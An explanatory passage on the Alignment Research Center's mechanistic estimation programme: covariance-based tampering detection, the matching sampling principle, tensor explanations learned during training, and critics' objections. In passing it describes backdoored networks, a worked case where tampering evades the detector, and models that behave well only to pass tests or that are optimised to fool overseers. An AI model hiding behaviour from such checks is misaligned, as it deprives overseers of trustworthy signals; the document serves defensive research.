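Averaged over the training data, the two middle terms vanish and the last one becomes Cov(A, B), which gives the rule for the mean of a product gate, E[AB] = ab + Cov(A, B). So on a single input, the product δAδB corresponds to the covariance. The estimator includes this product if the pair is on the list and otherwise uses zero, just as it does for the average. When A is itself a sum, C + D, the product splits into δCδB + δDδB, and the estimator keeps whichever of these parts are on the list.

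Suppose two sensors both read D + T, where D depends on the diamond and T on tampering. In training, D has mean 0 and variance 1, and T is always 0. The product of the two readings averages 1, all of which comes from the pair (D, D). Pairs that involve T contribute nothing in training, so a short list of pairs leaves them out.

A new input has D = 0.5 and T = 3, so both sensors read 3.5 and their product is 12.25. The list accounts for D² = 0.25 but not the other 12, which comes from the terms containing T, so the estimator flags the input.

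The test can also miss the case it is meant to catch. Suppose a robber takes the diamond, so that D falls to −1, and tampers with the sensors by T = 2 so that both read 1. The product of the readings is 1, and the list appears to account for all of it with D² = 1, because the omitted terms, −2, −2 and 4, cancel. A better test would examine the omitted terms one by one, or apply the list to each reading as well as to their product. If a deviation counts only when its variance is on the list, the list accounts for a reading of −1 while the sensor shows 1, so checking each reading makes the discrepancy obvious.

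With Gaussians fitted to measured activations, a simpler score is how improbable the new input's activations are. This score also depends on which covariances are on the list. If two units with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 take the values 2 and −2, a Gaussian that includes their covariance gives a point at least that unusual a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸. Without the covariance, the probability is about 1 in 55. A search for the shortest list that explains the average output might well drop this covariance, and the detector would then miss the input. The score also rises for unusual activations that have no effect on the output, so it is closer to ordinary anomaly detection than to what ARC wants.

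False alarms are another problem. Wu points out that a model might protect the diamond with a security technique that never came up in training. The usual explanation wouldn't cover it, even though the diamond would be safe. One possible fix is to install several cameras and raise the alarm only if some explanation that fits the training data predicts that the cameras will disagree on the new input. Tampering has to fool each camera separately, so leaving out part of the reasoning should make the predicted images inconsistent. A new way of guarding the diamond shouldn't make them inconsistent.

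ARC suggested backdoors as a first test. Someone trains a network to behave normally on ordinary data but produce very large outputs on inputs with a hidden trigger. The detector is given an input that contains the trigger and has to identify the backdoor as the cause of the large output. ARC expected this to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. At the time, ARC was working on the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the network's output varies over the training data. The small transformers in Wu's experiments probably fall outside that case, since covariance propagation didn't work well on them.

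## A network with a trained output layer: learning the tracked terms during training

Someone has to choose which terms to track in a trained network, and the methods so far don't test whether the choice is good enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a test in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Given the right explanation, an estimate calculated from the network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

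ARC wants such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a program that checks the model's outputs raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure gives good reason to treat the conditions as independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while waiting for an alarm would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

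### The conjecture in full

A network M with parameters θ takes a context c and a random input x. For a given c, the task is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the parameters an explanation π, such that:

- π is at most a constant times as long as θ.
- For any tolerance ε, G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
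- On average over random contexts, G is as accurate as sampling with 1/ε² runs:

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, G has as much time as about 10,000 runs take. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, so G's typical error can be at most 0.005.

The conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer of ARC says that the ban on generalising from samples also covers units inside the network. If two units are correlated on 100 samples, G must not treat them as correlated in general.

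ARC uses a circuit with 100 input bits to illustrate why a method with this handicap should keep up with sampling. Mean propagation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 random runs are enough to detect. Something must be causing the difference, and one of the two possibilities ARC considers is that different gates reuse the same inputs. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), for example, both inner gates use x₂, and mean propagation gives 1/16 instead of 1/8. In such cases, an explanation can identify the resulting correlation.

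The second possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing further explains the 49%, so the explanation specifies the ten bits and G tries all the combinations. If G can try only 512 of them, it counts half of the rest as giving 1. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. Because a mechanistic estimate may be only slightly better than sampling where the behaviour is partly patternless, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure.

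ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn π alongside θ, so updating one should take about as long as updating the other. On philosophical grounds, ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

### Why the context is random

ARC's first version of the principle, which had no context, had an obvious loophole. The explanation could contain the average output, and G would copy it.

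Adding a random context closes the loophole because π has to be fixed before c is drawn. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, about 10³⁰, and no explanation of the permitted length could list them all, so the explanation has to contain something that helps with most of them. A short context gives weaker protection. Ten bits give only 1,024 averages, and an explanation as long as a network with 10,000 weights has room for them all.

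ARC requires accuracy on average over contexts, because accuracy on every context is too much to expect. For example, a network could treat the context c as a computer program and run it on x. The average output of some programs is very hard to work out, and an explanation written before anyone chose the program couldn't help.

### Judging a list of correlations by error and computation

If the explanation is a list of correlations, its purpose is to help G use its limited time well. ARC suggests that π could list the covariances worth computing when there isn't time for them all, or add a few important third-order cumulants. In a layer 1,000 units wide, carrying every covariance through the weights takes about as long as running that layer 1,000 times, so if G only has time for 100 runs, it must leave out most of the covariances.

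The length limit starts to matter at order three. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 incoming weights, so a list within the limit can include every pair of units but only a small fraction of the third-order cumulants.

Surprise accounting would add a penalty for each entry on the list. The matching sampling principle adds none up to the length limit, though each entry takes time to compute. For the first arithmetic circuit, a list of all 21 pairs would be as acceptable as the list of three if both fitted the time limit. The principle therefore doesn't favour the shortest explanation, and it doesn't show when there is nothing left to explain. But it avoids the hardest questions about counting bits, such as what probability to assign to the outcome and how many inputs to count. And although a cherry-picked list may give the right answer for one context because its errors cancel, those errors are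 unlikely to cancel for most other contexts.

### A very wide network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights uses a network with n₀ inputs, one hidden layer with a very large number n₁ of units, and one output. The first-layer weights W keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights v. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights slightly after each example or small batch. The network multiplies each hidden unit's value by its weight in v, adds the results to get f(x), and applies a final activation function. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

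For wide networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues could ignore cumulants above a fixed order because those cumulants were small. That no longer works here, since training can set v so that the low-order contributions cancel and a high-order relation remains.

Suppose training makes f(x) very close to x₁x₂x₃, which a wide enough hidden layer can represent with a suitable activation function. Then f has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000. (Its third and fifth are zero.) If the final activation function takes the sixth power, the average output is

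E[f⁶] = κ₆ + 15κ₄ + 15 = 3,000 + 360 + 15 = 3,375.

An estimator that stopped at order two would return 15, and one that stopped at order four would return 375.

ARC instead describes f by its Hermite coefficients, which come from approximating f by a polynomial in the inputs and writing that polynomial as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of degree d form a table, or tensor, with d indices, each running over the inputs. The description of x₁x₂x₃ is very short, because the three-index tensor has a 1 in the six positions that contain 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and every other coefficient is zero.

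Contracting these tensors, which means multiplying entries that share an index and summing over the shared indices, gives the cumulants of f. For example, when f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, the only nonzero tensor is a 3 × 3 table T with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

| Cumulant of f | Contraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | ½ Σ TᵢⱼTᵢⱼ | 3 |
| Third order | Σ TᵢⱼTⱼₖTₖᵢ | 6 |
| Fourth order | 3 Σ TᵢⱼTⱼₖTₖₗTₗᵢ | 54 |

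For a quadratic function, every contraction joins copies of T in a ring, so matrix multiplication is enough to compute it. Tensors with three or more indices can also join in branching patterns, which are much more numerous and take longer to compute. In general, each cumulant is an infinite sum of such contractions.

The two problems are finding the tensors and adding up the contractions. ARC solves the first by supplying the tensors as the explanation π. π has enough room for all the necessary tensors as long as the number of sampling runs to be matched, 1/ε², is smaller than the number of hidden units. With 50 inputs and a million hidden units, the three-index tensor fits easily because it has 125,000 entries, but the four-index tensor would not fit because it has 6.25 million.

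The second problem was only partly solved in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC was looking for faster ways to contract the tensors and a way to skip contractions that hardly matter. A contraction can matter only if every tensor that arises while computing it has a large operator norm, so G can stop computing a contraction as soon as it reaches a tensor with a small norm. ARC could not say whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

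In mid-November 2026, the index of ARC's blog listed no later post on this case. Even a full solution would cover only networks with a single hidden layer, untrained first-layer weights and Gaussian inputs.

The earlier lists only named quantities, but the tensors contain numbers, which depend on both W and v. In the main conjecture, W would be the random context, and π would have to be chosen without using it. The tensors fit better into a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm follows the training and has access to both W and v.

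### Building the explanation during training

The main conjecture is that a good explanation exists, but using one also requires a way to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds an algorithm for this. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into parameters θ, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data, so E can follow everything that T does. E may take at most a constant times as long as T, and the error bound now applies on average over seeds as well as contexts. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total running time doubles, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

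For the two-layer network, ARC believes that E can learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent. This might work because the function f is a sum of hidden units weighted by v, so its Hermite coefficients are weighted sums too. When a training step changes v, each tensor changes by an amount that depends only on the change in v. E can therefore start with the tensors for the initial weights and add a correction at every step.

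Directly calculating the correction to a tensor with d indices takes about n₁n₀ᵈ operations, while the training step takes about n₁n₀. But the correction is a sum over very many random hidden units, so it should be close to its average over random W. That average depends only on the training example and takes about n₀ᵈ operations, which is manageable if n₀ᵈ is smaller than n₁. The small errors from using the average might still build up over many steps.

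Nobody has a comparable method for deep networks, where training changes every layer. ARC has suggested that π could be a compressed version of the network, a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the weights. Any structure that would make an estimator inaccurate should make the weights easier to compress. An estimator that worked on anything incompressible could then be applied to π instead of the weights θ.

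The Alignment Research Center has since said that this doesn't quite work. A network might first apply a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The structure might then be in the result, and compressing the weights wouldn't reveal it.

A compressed description can also take too long to unpack. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the trained network completely, but recovering the network from them means repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might need to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He calls these ideas "half-baked" and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

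Cryptography gives another reason to follow the training instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, a network's weights could be scrambled this way. An observer who recorded each piece of structure as training added it would not have to unscramble anything. By the same argument, the method may not work on a model whose training nobody recorded.

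### Could finding an explanation be as easy as finding the behaviour?

Christiano made the basic case for learning explanations in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He argued that once there is a formal score for explanations, finding an explanation becomes a search problem that we can compare with the search that found the model.

Suppose first that the explanation has no more parameters than the model. If training tried every possible model, trying every possible explanation would take no longer. Real training is closer to a local search, which makes small changes and keeps those that help. The argument then requires that, at each step, a good explanation of the current model can be turned into a good explanation of the next model by a change no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thought that if the argument held for local search, it would probably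 hold for gradient descent too.

The first assumption fails for the Game of Life, whose patterns can take longer to describe than its rules. Christiano answered that gliders produce a large correlation only because the simulation is big enough for them to keep appearing by chance. A search that tries random patterns, using as much computation as the simulation, will therefore find gliders about as quickly. So he revised the conjecture to say that explaining a behaviour is no harder than finding the model *and running it*.

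This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. A small change to a network might require a large change to its explanation. For example, a single training step might make two existing parts of a network work together for the first time, and an explanation that had treated them as unrelated would then need many new entries. In 2022 Christiano had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

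He also argued that failure would be informative. If no efficient method can tell a plan that keeps people safe from one that only makes them look safe on camera, then even perfect labels for past cases wouldn't let anyone train a reliable detector. The difficulty would affect other approaches to alignment as well as ARC's.

### Advice that the estimator cannot check

G uses the tensors in π without checking them, and in general ARC doesn't require G to be able to check an explanation. One reason is that the train-and-explain conjecture already includes a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over training runs. If E regularly produced false explanations, the estimates would be wrong and the guarantee would fail.

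The other reason is that some true advice has no short proof. Suppose T generates a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high only by luck, so the structure of the chosen network doesn't explain it. E has a record of the selection and can pass that record to G, but G could confirm it only by repeating much of the search.

If 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates behaved like unrelated random functions, the most extreme average would, by luck, be about 37 standard deviations from its expected value. ARC says a version with checkable advice would have to multiply G's allowed time by the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, G would need a million times as long, which ARC doubts would be feasible in practice.

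The guarantee covers only the algorithm E that someone has shown to work. It does not cover an explanation from another source, or from an E whose training rewarded reassuring estimates. The design of E is therefore critical when there is no verification.

### A test with 432 parameters

The AlgZoo collection shows that much work remains even for tiny networks. For the 32-parameter network that outputs the position of the second-largest of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases to check, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

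The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. It reads ten numbers one at a time and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one unit roughly tracks the largest number so far, with a delay, and that several others calculate the largest number with one input left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

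ARC has described a recognisable mechanism, but this does not yet give an estimate of the network's accuracy. The account covers only five of the 16 units, and most of the others have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. It also leaves out the approximation errors, which matter more in the more complicated units. ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success "a major research breakthrough". Since one estimate can be close by chance, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and measuring the average error over many altered networks.

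In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter reported a tool that computes the accuracy exactly from the weights and gets 0.953019, the same as the sampled figure to six decimal places. The code is private. A sampled average would normally need about 200 billion inputs to be that precise, so the match suggests that the tool was sorting the errors in a sample, in which case its result would not be a mechanistic estimate.

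### Regularities that come from data

The AlgZoo tasks and the random networks have inputs drawn from a known formula, but much of what a language model does reflects facts about the world. It completes "Barack" with "Obama" because that name follows "Barack" in its training text, and nothing in the weights explains why a man of that name became famous. Critics of the plan, including a former ARC researcher, doubt that explanations can handle such regularities.

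One could treat them as brute facts, like the axioms of a proof, but it is hard to decide where to stop. If "the model behaves well when asked to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation will miss a model that behaves well only to pass its tests. An explanation can also go too deep. If a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a search for the best explanation might use up its whole budget discovering that gravity explains both, even though the model doesn't use gravity.

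Winer, replying for ARC, treats the data and the model differently. We can only learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help by observation, so sampling is acceptable for the data. Training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised the data in that way unless someone has poisoned it. So an estimator may learn about the world from samples, as long as it works out mechanistically what the model does with them.

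In simple cases, using samples to estimate an unknown parameter and then calculating the answer can be more accurate than running the network on the samples. Suppose we have 1,000 samples of an input x, know that it is Gaussian with variance 1, and don't know that its mean is 0. A network outputs 1 if x exceeds 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. Running the network on the samples gives a typical error of about 0.12 percentage points, nearly as large as the answer. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability, the typical error is about 0.014 points. The improvement depends on x being Gaussian even far from its mean.

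For realistic data we would need a learned model of the inputs, such as an image generator, which would contain regularities of its own. Winer's distinction isn't enough to determine which of a language model's habits belong to nature and which to the model. He says ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though it now sees them as a series of bounded technical questions. One of ARC's most ambitious goals, according to *Returning to ARC*, is to separate what a model has learned about its environment from the rest of its computation.

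### ARC's odds and its critics

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, again ARC's executive director, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. A language model's success rate on randomly generated mathematics problems is just as well defined as those patterns, but so far it can be predicted only by running the model.

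Christiano's second bet, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. People have both found and explained thousands of mathematical patterns by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what it finds. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since mathematicians tend to study patterns they have some hope of understanding.

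The former researcher mentioned above puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals near zero, while Christiano puts it at 10%. One commenter compared the plan to betting that P = NP. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but had little to do with whether P = NP. The conjecture is about explaining behaviours that training has already found, and it doesn't require an efficient solution to every search problem.

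Another commenter objected that whether a model is aligned depends on what people want and on what happens in the world, so it could not be determined by explaining the model's computation. Christiano agrees that part of the problem is unsolved. For now, ARC works only on quantities with exact definitions. He has ideas but no complete method for handling facts without exact definitions, such as whether a diamond is really in the vault.

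He uses a chess program to illustrate what success would look like. The estimated probability of winning would fall in positions where the program was going to stop trying to win, without anyone having to play out the games. This would happen even though the explanation would never contain the statement that the program had stopped trying.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning. Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup in case methods like these stop working on more capable systems. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6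 to 12 months.
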